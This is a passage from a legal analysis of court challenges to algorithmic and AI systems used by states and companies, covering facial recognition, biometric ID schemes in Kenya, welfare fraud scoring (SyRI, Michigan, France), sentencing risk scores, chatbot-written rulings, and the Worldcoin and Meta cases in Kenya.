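This approach to proof may be the most useful part of the judgment for claimants elsewhere. A state should not benefit from keeping no records of a system, and a court can infer from the circumstances that the police used it.

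The judges strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough, but they decided the privacy claim on whether using facial recognition against Glukhin was necessary. He had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, and his offence was minor. Live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and prosecuting him fell far short of that. A better policy document would not have changed the result, because the violation lay in what the police used the software for. The court did not say that facial recognition would be unjustified against serious crime.

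The judgment had no practical effect in Moscow. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022, and a Russian law passed that June forbids compliance with any judgment of the European Court of Human Rights that took effect after 15 March. The judgment remains an authority for courts in the Council of Europe's 46 member states.

### Buenos Aires: oversight on paper

Buenos Aires began using facial recognition to find fugitives in April 2019. The software compared faces in the city's camera network with a national list of people wanted by the courts. The list contained errors. In 2019 the police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days because somebody had entered his identity number in the record of a robbery suspect with the same name. The software had worked properly, so a more accurate algorithm would not have helped him.

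The digital rights group Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino brought a collective constitutional claim based on privacy, data protection and equality. A judge suspended the system in April 2022 after finding that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people from the national identity registry, although the fugitive list contained only tens of thousands. In September another judge ruled that the city had deployed the system unconstitutionally.

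Unlike South Wales, Buenos Aires had a statute, which the city legislature had amended in 2020 to authorise the system. But the oversight the statute called for, by a legislative commission and the city's ombudsman, was not working, and the city had not assessed the effects on personal data before launching the system. The appeal court upheld the ruling in April 2023. It allowed the city to restart the system only once the oversight bodies were functioning and the city had studied the system's effects, including whether the software treats some groups worse than others. In 2024 the system was still off, and the city government wanted to restart it.

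### Kenya: two identity schemes and one missing document

Kenya's cases concern identity databases used to check a person's fingerprints or face against a stored record when they enrol or ask for a service. The first scheme, Huduma Namba ("service number" in Swahili), was meant to give every resident a single number and card. The government registered about 37 million people in 2019. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority that has long struggled to obtain identity documents, challenged the scheme with other groups.

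In January 2020 three High Court judges ruled that collecting DNA and the location of people's homes was intrusive and unnecessary, and therefore unconstitutional. They let the rest of the scheme continue on condition that the state first adopted comprehensive rules for it. The state issued rules that October and began handing out cards in November.

The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law organisation, went back to court because the state had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, which Kenya's Data Protection Act requires before high-risk processing. The government replied that it had collected the data before the Act came into force. In October 2021 the High Court rejected that defence, quashed the rollout and ordered the state to complete an assessment first. The next government, under William Ruto, abandoned the scheme, on which Kenya had reportedly spent more than ten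 billion shillings (about $69 million).

Its replacement, Maisha Namba, included a chip card, a digital identity, a personal number and a national population register. The High Court halted that too in December 2023. According to *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*, the state had again not carried out a DPIA, and the court also found that it had not involved the public adequately. The court lifted the halt in February 2024. Another order stopped the scheme in July, but the court lifted it in August, and Kenya has continued to issue the cards.

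The state made the same mistake twice, which suggests that losing the first case did too little to deter it. But the DPIA requirement gave Kenyan claimants an argument that was easy to prove, because the court only had to check whether the document existed. The argument has also worked against Worldcoin, an iris-scanning company.

### Cameras in African cities

*Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa* (Mutuma, 2025) lists 14 African states that use smart policing or "safe city" systems, including Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, supply many of these systems. Uganda bought a facial recognition camera system from Huawei for $126 million after its security officials travelled to Algiers to look at a similar one. Ugandan police said they used the cameras to trace suspects after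 the protests of November 2020, in which more than 50 people died.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the list suggests. Mutuma cites reports that officials in Uganda and Zambia used AI surveillance, with help from Huawei technicians, to spy on political opponents. The reports describe the interception of private messages, which does not require AI, and Huawei has denied the allegations. Mutuma also points out that not all surveillance technology in Africa uses AI.

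No court in these countries is known to have stopped a police facial recognition system. Kenya's record suggests that weak courts are not the whole explanation, because its judges repeatedly halted identity schemes, but those rulings did not affect Nairobi's camera network. Everyone had to enrol in the Huduma Namba identity scheme, so everyone knew about it, and the government had published the law behind it. A camera network can start operating without anyone enrolling. Mutuma finds that governments do not buy or deploy these systems transparently, which leaves a claimant with no contract, watchlist or policy to put before a judge.

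The South African journalist Sam Sole learned from papers in an unrelated court case that the state had tapped his phone. With this proof, he and his organisation, amaBhungane, challenged the country's interception law. In 2021, the Constitutional Court ruled that the law lacked adequate safeguards, partly because it never required the state to tell people afterwards that it had monitored them. The court also found that no law authorised the state's bulk interception of communications. An African court could apply the same reasoning to cameras that operate without specific rules.

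Kenya's constitution also lets people sue in the public interest without having suffered harm themselves, and the country has organisations with the lawyers and money to do so. Where claimants lack these advantages, they may first have to request documents such as the procurement contract or the data protection impact assessment. These could supply the proof, and claimants could challenge a refusal to release them.

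### Does better paperwork always win?

South Wales Police, the Met and the Kenyan government went ahead with facial recognition or biometric identification after writing new rules or after a court lifted its order. Mauritius likewise kept biometrics in its plans after Maharajah Madhewoo's complaint. This is to be expected when a ruling is about missing rules or safeguards, because the authority can add them afterwards.

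Some of the changes still protect people. South Wales Police can no longer put someone on a watchlist just because they interest an officer. The Court of Appeal called immediate deletion of unmatched faces "crucial", and the Met's policy requires it. A force also has to test its software for bias, not just fill in a form. In Kenya, the court ruled against collecting DNA and home locations because it found this unnecessary, so better rules would not have revived that part of the scheme.

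The Buenos Aires case suggests that a ruling about safeguards may last longer if it requires outside oversight. A police force can write its own policy in a few months, but the city could not produce a functioning legislative commission or an independent audit by itself. Claimants may therefore gain more by asking for outside oversight as a condition of restarting a system than by asking only for clearer rules.

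A claimant who wants to stop a system permanently has to win on necessity or on the final balancing test. She risks a ruling that the system is proportionate, which police elsewhere could then cite. But against permanent cameras in London, she would have better evidence than Bridges had. She could challenge the policy as a whole and ask the judges to count everyone scanned. On the Croydon figures, about 2,700 people were scanned for each arrest, and the judges would need to know how many of the arrests were for serious offences.

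## Have courts stopped automated decisions about benefits, jobs and punishment?

Courts have stopped systems that flagged people as likely benefit cheats, set disabled people's care budgets, and marked teachers for dismissal. They have been more willing to accept a secret risk score at sentencing. The claimants relied mostly on two arguments, neither of which depends on a law about AI.

### Reasons and justification

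Due process is the American term for the principle that the state must let people know and contest its reasons before it takes something from them. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property without it. Since *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court has treated welfare benefits as a form of property. Under *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Secret software does badly on that test because nobody outside the agency can find its mistakes.

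Article 47 of Kenya's constitution and section 33 of South Africa's also entitle people to written reasons when an official decision harms their rights, and Article 7 of the African Charter gives everyone the right to have their cause heard.

The other argument is that scoring people from their merged records interferes with their privacy, so the state has to justify it. A judge can't assess whether the scoring is proportionate if the state won't show how the system works. A claimant using this argument doesn't need to show a wrong decision, so she can challenge a whole system before anyone loses a benefit. A due process claim usually needs people whom the system has already harmed, but they can often recover what they lost.

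### SyRI: a system nobody could check

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), was a Dutch government tool for finding fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax office, asked the social affairs minister to run a project. A separate agency replaced people's names with codes, combined the files and ran them through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and flagged anyone above a fixed cut-off. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then reviewed the flagged people under their real names and sent a "risk report" on those who seemed worth investigating.

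The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, including tax, housing and debts. The government could keep a risk report for two years without telling the person, although she could ask to see the register. The government had used SyRI only in what officials called problem districts.

Privacy groups sued in March 2018, and a trade union later joined them. They won in February 2020, as The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) sets out. The judges accepted much of the government's case, agreeing that benefit fraud cost so much that there was a pressing need to fight it, and that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked. They declined to decide whether the law was clear enough.

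The government lost on the final balancing step of the proportionality test. It had refused to disclose the risk model, even to the court, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It said SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records, but the judges said they could not check this. They also could not tell whether the inspectorate had validated the warning signs, or whether the model linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The secrecy would also make it hard for a person with a risk report against her to defend herself.

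The judges also objected that no independent body reviewed a project before it began. Each agency judged whether its own data was necessary, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

The claimants won without proving much about how SyRI treated any individual. The court dismissed the claims of two private individuals as inadmissible but allowed the privacy groups' claims to proceed. Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, had submitted a brief against SyRI. According to the American Society of International Law, he called the ruling a "clear victory" for those worried about digital welfare systems.

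The Hague District Court's ruling against SyRI was narrow. It left room for a secret model if other legal safeguards made up for the secrecy, and an independent inspector with full access might be enough. It annulled only the provisions on SyRI itself, so Section 64 of the same act, which lets agencies pool their data to fight fraud, remained in force.

### What replaced SyRI

The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI under that name. In 2022 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports revealed that the ministry had kept running neighbourhood fraud projects with a reduced version of the tool. Parliament meanwhile took up a bill on data sharing by partnerships of public and private bodies, which opponents called "Super SyRI". The Senate passed it in 2024, and it took effect in 2025. The law covers four partnerships, including regional centres against organised crime and a network that traces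 unexplained wealth. Each has a committee that advises on whether its work is lawful. That is more supervision than SyRI had, though the court had criticised SyRI's steering group partly because its advice was not binding.

The ruling also did not help people harmed by other Dutch systems. The tax office used a risk model for childcare benefits that treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The office wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, some for more than they could ever repay, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The SyRI claimants had challenged one statute, which the tax office's model did not depend on.

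### Idaho: a formula built on bad records

In 2011 Idaho's health department began using a new formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell. The department's letters did not explain why. When families asked, the department called the formula a trade secret, although it had developed the formula itself and was using it to allocate public money.

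The families sued in January 2012 with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, in *K.W. v Armstrong*. The litigation gave them access to the formula and its data, and their experts found that the department had thrown out about two-thirds of its records as incomplete or implausible before building the formula on the rest. In March 2016 a federal judge, Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to be arbitrary, and that the notices and appeals did not give people a fair chance to contest their budgets. The case covered about 4,000 people.

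Idaho lost both because its letters did not adequately explain the formula and because its own data did not support the numbers it used to allocate care. Better letters would have fixed only the first problem. *K.W.* is therefore a stronger precedent for claimants than most transparency cases, but it is harder to repeat because it took experts, years of litigation and a judge willing to order disclosure.

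Arkansas, which began cutting home care hours with another formula in 2016, lost more quickly. Lawyers found that the software mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy, but the state courts ruled against the state because officials had not properly notified the public before making the change. As with Kenya's missing impact assessments, the claimants only had to show that the state had skipped a required step.

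### Houston: the vendor's secret and the teacher's job

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly with software from SAS. The software estimated how much each teacher had raised her pupils' test results above what their past results predicted. In 2012 the district set a goal of removing at least 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept the source code secret, and the district did not check the scores.

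The teachers' union sued in 2014. Its expert got limited access to the software but could not reproduce any of the scores. Each score also depended on other teachers' scores. The district said it could not correct one teacher's score after the analysis had ended, because this would mean recalculating the whole district's scores and changing other teachers' results.

In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, let the due process claim go to trial. He observed that anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that a teacher facing dismissal had no way to find out. He dismissed the union's separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be rational, since the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The accuracy argument that worked in Idaho failed in Houston, where the judge had much less evidence about how the software went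 wrong.

SAS had a legitimate interest in its code, and Smith did not order the company to publish it. He held that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This is the most useful answer to trade secrecy in any of these cases, because a judge who follows it doesn't have to weigh a company's property against a person's rights. The public body has to find a method that it can explain.

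The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores while teachers could not independently test them, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

### Michigan: tens of thousands of false accusations

From October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to look for fraud. When an employer reported a claimant's wages for a whole quarter, the software could spread them evenly across every week, including weeks when she was out of work and had honestly reported earning nothing. It then treated the mismatch with her own reports as a sign of lying. The agency sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't answer within ten days, or gave the wrong answer, the software issued a fraud finding against her. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty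 of four times the amount, and could take the money from her wages or tax refund.

The agency stopped letting the software decide by itself in August 2015. It later reviewed its fraud findings from this period, as part of the outcome of a federal lawsuit:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

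Those figures mean about 44,000 false findings of fraud. Many governments promise that a human will always be involved, but the lower row suggests that this may offer little protection. Staff roughly halved the error rate but were still wrong in more than four out of ten cases.

Michigan had refunded about $21 million by 2017, but the refunds did not compensate people who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes in the meantime. Grant Bauserman, whom the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had wrongly accused, had sued for compensation in 2015 in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state first argued that the claimants were too late, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from the day the state took their money, not the day it accused them. The state then argued that nobody could claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. The court rejected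 that argument by four votes to three in July 2022. Michigan agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

About 3,000 people were eligible, which works out at less than $7,000 each before legal fees. Most of the 44,000 got, at most, their money back. The 2022 ruling still matters because a state that has to pay damages has a reason to test its software before using it. Nothing comparable followed from the SyRI ruling, which only ended the use of the system.

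### Wisconsin: the secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis was the driver in a 2013 drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before he was sentenced, a court official gave the judge a report from COMPAS, software that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The report rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the report violated his right to due process, because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not disclose how it calculated the scores.

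In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It allowed judges to go on using COMPAS if the report came with written warnings:

- the company's secrecy hides how much each factor counts;
- nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population;
- some studies had suggested that it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- it needs constant monitoring and adjustment.

A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

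Loomis's case differed from the Houston teachers' in three ways. He could check the inputs to his score, which came from his own answers and public records, whereas the teachers could not see the data behind theirs. The judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, while the Houston district had made the scores a reason for dismissal. Loomis also had no evidence that his score was wrong. His challenge was harder still because American judges may consider a wide range of information at sentencing, much of it untested.

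The distinction about inputs is weak because Loomis could confirm that the software had his age and criminal record right, but could not find out how much either had counted. The warnings do not help, since a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still does not know whether to discount it a little or ignore it. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the Wisconsin justices, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case, but the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

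The distinction based on the score's role is better, but it depends on believing the judge. Hardly any judge will say that software decided a sentence, so the rule is easy to satisfy, and a defendant can do little if the score influenced the judge more than the judge admitted.

A year later, the Kansas Court of Appeals was stricter. It held in *State v Walls* (2017) that a defendant was entitled to see his whole risk assessment, not only the summary page, because the judge had relied on it in setting his probation conditions. An officer had scored that assessment from a questionnaire, so disclosing it settled most of the problem. With COMPAS, the weights would have to be disclosed as well.

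Canada's Supreme Court considered prison risk tools in *Ewert v Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, had complained since 2000 that psychologists had developed the tests mainly on non-Indigenous people. His constitutional claims failed because he could not show that the tests were biased. He won under a prisons statute that requires the authorities to take reasonable steps to keep accurate information, because they had known of the concern for years and had not investigated it. The statute made the prison service, rather than the prisoner, responsible for testing the tools, a result no claimant in Wisconsin had achieved.

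### France: a challenge still waiting

The French case, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, combines the problems of SyRI and Michigan on a larger scale. France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, analyses data on more than 32 million people each month and calculates over 13 million risk scores (La Quadrature du Net, *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026). A person's score rises if they have a low income, are unemployed, or receive the minimum income or a disability benefit.

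Cnaf (2026) describes the model as a decision aid that helps inspectors choose which files to check. A high score does not stop anyone's benefits, so the agency is in a better position than Michigan was. But the SyRI judges held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no sanction follows, and a household inspection is more intrusive than a hidden report.

Fifteen organisations applied to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, after Cnaf failed to answer their demand that it stop. Ten more have since joined. According to La Quadrature du Net, they rely on data protection law and the ban on discrimination, and argue among other things that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination. In October 2025 the French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, submitted an opinion supporting the discrimination claim.

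Cnaf's documents may be the claimants' best evidence. The claimants obtained an internal study from 2025 that they say acknowledges discriminatory effects. In November 2025 a working group of Cnaf's ethics committee discussed the high risk of litigation over targeting models in Europe. The meeting notes, Cnaf (2025), record a warning that the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about choosing files at random, and that any targeting would need a very rigorous justification. Random checks would spread the burden evenly but catch fewer errors for the same number of inspections, so a court would have to decide how much unequal treatment the extra accuracy of targeting can justify.

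On 15 January 2026, Cnaf published the source code of a new model it had just begun to use. Five days later it was still defending the secrecy of its current code in a court filing, as La Quadrature du Net pointed out to the judges. The change of model could also complicate the case, because the claimants challenged a decision about the older model, from 2018. According to La Quadrature du Net, the claimants asked for the older model's code on 28 January and had received no reply when they filed their next observations. The internal study covers both models, which should help the claimants if Cnaf argues that the problem no longer exists.

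The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would guide courts in all member states. They expected a hearing in spring 2026. No ruling had appeared by early December.

The same court can move faster on a narrower request. In May 2026 it considered the government's online platform for residence permits, which did not always let people correct errors, even when the authorities had wrongly refused a renewal because they had not recorded the previous permit. Conseil d'État's *Public services* (2026) records that the court gave the authorities six months to let users report mistakes and update their applications. The platform did not use AI, but the same order would also suit an automated benefits system.

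### When the official uses a chatbot

Generative AI raises the due process argument in a new form. The reasons behind a risk score are hidden, but a chatbot can write fluent reasons that nobody used to reach the decision, or cite judgments that do not exist. Courts have had to deal with both problems since 2023.

Colombia's Constitutional Court gave the fullest ruling. A judge in Cartagena had decided that a health insurer must pay for an autistic child's treatment without charging the family, and had included answers from ChatGPT in his judgment. In T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before asking the chatbot. It held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges who use it must say so and check what it produces. It told the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which the council adopted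 that December. The ruling has the same weakness as *Loomis*, because it relies on the judge's own account of when he made up his mind.

In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction because the judgment still contained a line from a chatbot offering the text ready to copy and paste. The court could not tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own, and it ordered a new trial before a different judge.

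The clearest example from a government agency is *KMG Wires* (October 2025), in which India's Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment of about 279 million rupees because the tax office had relied on three judgments that did not exist. The court warned officials against trusting AI results without checking them and sent the case back for a fresh decision. In June 2025, an appeals court in the US state of Georgia did much the same with a divorce order that relied on invented cases.

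The best-known African rulings concern lawyers. In *Mavundla* (January 2025), a South African high court could find only two of the nine cases cited in an application for leave to appeal, and referred the lawyers to their professional regulator. The same reasoning extends fairly easily to officials, since South Africa's constitution requires administrative action to be lawful and reasonable, and a refusal letter that cites an invented rule is neither. Claimants also have an advantage that the Houston teachers lacked, because anyone with access to a law library can show that a judgment doesn't exist without seeing a trade secret. Invented facts, or a chatbot's slanted summary of a person's file, would be much harder to detect.

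### Proof, secrets and years

Each court gave a different answer when someone refused to open the system:

| Case | Who kept the secret, and why | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI | The government, to stop people evading detection | Held the secrecy against the government and annulled the law |
| *K.W.*, Idaho | The government, as a trade secret | Examined the formula after the litigation brought it out |
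| Houston | SAS, as a trade secret | Left the secret alone and put the policy at risk |
| *Loomis* | Northpointe, as a trade secret | Accepted the secrecy and required warnings |

Colombia's Constitutional Court, in T-067 of 2025, ordered the state to release the source code of CoronApp, the government's pandemic app, to a researcher who had requested it under the right of access to public information. He did not have to show that the app had harmed him. Many African constitutions and statutes contain the same right of access.

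Governments have a real argument for secrecy, because some people would arrange their affairs to stay under the cut-off if a benefits office published every warning sign and its weight. The argument is much weaker for facts that people can't easily change, such as having a disability or raising children alone, and it doesn't explain why a judge or an independent auditor should not see the model in private. It doesn't apply to Idaho's formula, which set care budgets and was not used to detect fraud.

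The delays were long in every case:

| System | In use from | Claim filed | Result | Years from first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 2014 | March 2018 | Law annulled, February 2020 | 6 |
| Idaho care budgets | 2011 | January 2012 | Judgment, March 2016 | About 5 |
| Houston teacher scores | 2011 | 2014 | Settlement, October 2017 | About 6 |
| Michigan fraud software | October 2013 | 2015 | Compensation approved, January 2024 | 10 |
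| French benefits scores | 2010s | October 2024 | Pending | Unknown |

Part of the delay came before anyone sued. Four years passed between the SyRI law and the summons because the people being scored did not know it. In Idaho, everyone got a letter showing a lower benefit amount, and the families were in court within months. A duty to notify people would therefore shorten the wait more than faster judges would, and officials can adopt one without new technology.

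Early court orders also matter because they can protect people years before a final judgment. While the Idaho case was pending, the judge protected the plaintiffs' budgets, and in 2014 he extended the order to everyone affected, two years before the final judgment. In Michigan, the software kept accusing people for almost two years, and the agency kept collecting. Someone living on unemployment benefit can lose her home in much less time than that, so her lawyer's first priority is to get the system suspended, or at least the debt collection, before arguing about how the software works.

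## Can constitutional rights bind the companies behind AI systems?

Houston's teachers sued their school district and not SAS, the company that wrote the scoring software, because the US Constitution binds governments but generally not private companies. Some other constitutions also apply between private parties, which lawyers call horizontal effect. Under such a constitution, someone harmed by an AI system can sue the company for violating her rights without having to show that the state failed to protect her. Such claims have reached courts in Kenya and Nigeria.

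### One loan refusal under four constitutions

Suppose a private lender's app uses a model that gives applicants from one ethnic group lower credit scores than others with the same income and debts. Whether a rejected applicant can rely on the constitution against the lender depends on the country she lives in.

| Country | Whom the bill of rights binds | Her claim against the lender |
|---|---|---|
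| Kenya | The state and "all persons" (Article 20) | Directly under the constitution |
| South Africa | The state, and private parties where the right suits them (section 8) | Yes, but through the equality statute |
| India | The state and, since 2023, private parties for some rights | Uncertain for equality, stronger for privacy |
| United States | Governments, with few exceptions | None under the constitution, only under lending statutes |

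Kenya's constitution covers companies most clearly, because Article 260 defines a "person" to include a company. But a constitutional right can't apply to a company in quite the same way as it applies to the state. Police need a law that authorises them to scan faces, whereas a company may do whatever the law does not forbid. The first step of the proportionality test, which requires a legal basis, therefore doesn't suit a company well, and a judge has to find another standard for what the company should have done.

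Section 8 of South Africa's constitution requires judges to consider the nature of a right and of the duty it would impose when deciding whether it binds a private party. In *Juma Musjid* (2011) the Constitutional Court held that a private trust, which owned the land under a public school, had a duty not to impair the pupils' right to education. A duty to leave people alone, such as not collecting their data, is easier to impose on a company than a duty to provide something. South African courts also expect claimants to use any statute that gives effect to a right, so they can rely on the constitution directly only where the statutes leave a gap or are defective.

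India's rule is the newest and the least settled. In *Kaushal Kishor v State of Uttar Pradesh* (January 2023), four of five Supreme Court judges held that people can enforce the rights in Articles 19 and 21, which include free speech, life and liberty, against private parties. Justice B.V. Nagarathna disagreed and would mostly have left people to ordinary legal remedies. The case arose from a politician's remarks about a gang rape, and the majority gave little guidance on which companies owe which duties. The Supreme Court has treated privacy as part of Article 21 since 2017, so a claim about the lender's use of personal data would fit the ruling. The ruling did not cover Article 14, the general right to equality. Article 15 forbids discrimination in access to shops, and the applicant could try to extend that to a lending app.

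American courts apply the state action rule, under which only conduct attributable to government can violate most constitutional rights. A private company counts as the state if it performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed, if the government compels its conduct, or if the two act jointly. In *West v Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor who treated prisoners under contract counted as the state, so a firm that runs an AI system for a prison might too. A company does not count as the state merely because it is large. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not bind YouTube, although billions of people use it.

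### Worldcoin: who could sue, and whom

Worldcoin is an identity and cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its operators scan people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb so that those people can later prove online that they are human. One consent form also covered comparing people's iris data, improving the company's algorithms and training AI models on the images.

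In July 2023 the project began signing up the public in Kenya, offering 25 of its tokens, worth about 7,000 shillings ($45), for a scan. The government suspended it on 2 August. Later that month the Katiba Institute and four other organisations went to the High Court. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, decided on 5 May 2025, Justice Roselyne Aburili dealt with the companies' objections, most of which any foreign AI company could raise.

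The companies argued that the organisations had no right to sue because they had not had their own eyes scanned. Aburili relied on Articles 22 and 258 of the constitution, which allow claims in the public interest. The case concerned both people who had already been scanned and people the offer might still attract. Public-interest standing is much easier to establish than victim status before the Human Rights Committee.

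The companies also said that the organisations should have complained to the Data Protection Commissioner first. But the Data Protection Act lets only "data subjects", the people the data is about, lodge a complaint, and an organisation cannot be one. Aburili held that nobody has to exhaust a remedy that is not open to them. The companies had correctly replied that the organisations could have asked the Commissioner to investigate on her own initiative, but an applicant can't insist on that. The Commissioner's office supported the organisations on this point.

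Four of the five companies, based in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, argued that they had not been properly served with the court papers. Kenyan rules require a judge's permission to serve papers abroad, but the organisations had instead served the companies' agents in Kenya, which the rules allow. The companies' Nairobi lawyers then filed a defence and attended hearings, and raised the objection only in their closing submissions. Aburili held that the companies had waived it. She added that courts should not insist rigidly on old procedures when email is faster and often more secure.

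That reasoning would not help against every AI company. Worldcoin needed people in Kenya to hold the Orbs, so it had agents there. A company that offers a chatbot from abroad may have no agent in the country and may never answer the claim. The claimant would then need the judge's permission to serve papers abroad, and afterwards a foreign court willing to enforce the judgment.

The fifth company, the Kenyan firm Platinum De Plus, argued that judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions, is available only against public bodies. Aburili held that the court can also make judicial review orders against a private company that performs a public function or violates constitutional rights, since Article 20 binds private persons too. She noted that Kenya's Fair Administrative Action Act also covers some private decisions that affect people's legal rights.

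This last point could matter more for AI than the rest of the case, because the same Act implements the constitutional right to written reasons. If the Act covers automated refusals by banks or insurers, a Kenyan customer could demand from a company the kind of explanation that Idaho families had to win from a state agency. The court in Aburili did not decide whether it does, and another judge could read the Act more narrowly.

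### Can a company buy consent?

The companies said people had taken part voluntarily. Aburili found the consent was not free, specific or informed, because people might have felt pressured to agree in order to get the tokens, and there was no evidence that the offer dealt properly with the risks. In her view, the companies were "luring desperate and poor Kenyans" to sidestep the requirement of informed consent.

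Her reasoning on payment is the weaker part of the judgment. She did not explain how a token differs from a supermarket loyalty discount, which people also receive in exchange for data. Some companies pay people to record their voices or faces for AI training, and it is unclear from the judgment whether a fair, clearly explained payment would invalidate their consent. A judge would probably consider how poor the people were, how sensitive the data was and whether they could get it back.

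The other defects are easier to apply to AI companies. One signature covered several purposes, so nobody could agree to an identity check without also agreeing to AI training. Some operators had installed the app and accepted the terms on people's behalf. The company also paid operators for each person they enrolled, according to the Commissioner's lawyers. An AI company could avoid all of these defects by asking separately about each use and letting users answer for themselves.

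Aburili treated the companies' breaches of the Data Protection Act as also violating the constitutional right to privacy. The Act therefore set the standard of conduct, while the constitution gave the organisations standing to sue and allowed the judge to choose which orders to make.

### The deletion order

Aburili prohibited the companies from collecting or using iris data in Kenya without an adequate data protection impact assessment, or with consent obtained by offering the cryptocurrency. She quashed their decision to collect the data and ordered them to erase it within seven days, under the Commissioner's supervision. She refused to order the government to write guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, because the Commissioner had shown that work on legislation was under way.

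The companies deleted the data, but not within a week. Nation's *Worldcoin* reports that officials from the Commissioner's office travelled to Germany, where the servers were, and had supervised the deletion by November 2025. The court then ordered the office to tell the public, which it did on 20 January 2026, eight months after the judgment, according to Nairobi Law Monthly (2026). The office confirmed in its notice that the company had deleted "all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens" (quoted in Kagonye, 2026, *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*).

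No appeal has been reported, and Nation describes the case as closed. The deletion is one of the clearest examples of a court order about biometric data taking effect abroad. Worldcoin had a reason to cooperate because it could not operate in Kenya again without meeting the legal requirements.

The order covered the biometric data and did not mention AI models. If the company had already trained a model on the Kenyan images, as its consent form allowed, the order did not expressly require it to retrain or withdraw that model. A claimant who wants that remedy would have to ask for it and show that the model was trained on the unlawful data.

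The order also came late. The Commissioner's office had known about the scans since March 2022, and that June it told the American company to restrict them. On 14 September the company's lawyers emailed that their clients would proceed anyway. The same office's certificate registering the German company as a data controller is dated the next day. In May 2023 the office told both companies to stop, shortly before the sign-up drive that drew the crowds.

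### Meareg v Meta: the claim against an algorithm

The organisations that challenged Worldcoin could point to a statute that the companies had broken. In Abrham Meareg's case against Meta, Facebook's owner, the claimants are asking Kenyan judges to apply the constitution to the recommendation algorithm that chooses which posts each user sees.

Meareg's father, Meareg Amare, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. During the Tigray war, Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigrayan armed movement. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts that users called him a snake and that some commenters urged readers to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts.

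Meareg filed a petition in Nairobi in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute. Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International who lives in Kenya, had also been the target of posts and says he can't safely go home. They asked for about $2 billion in restitution funds for victims, more moderators in Nairobi, and changes to how Facebook treats violent content.

The High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) sets out the rights they rely on:

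- life, because Meta failed to take down posts that led to deaths;
- dignity and freedom from violence, because the algorithm recommended incitement and hatred to users in Kenya;
- privacy, because Meta left up posts that revealed personal details;
- equality, because Meta treated users in other countries better than users in Africa;
- fair administrative action, because Meta did not enforce its own published standards;
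- consumers' rights to health and safety.

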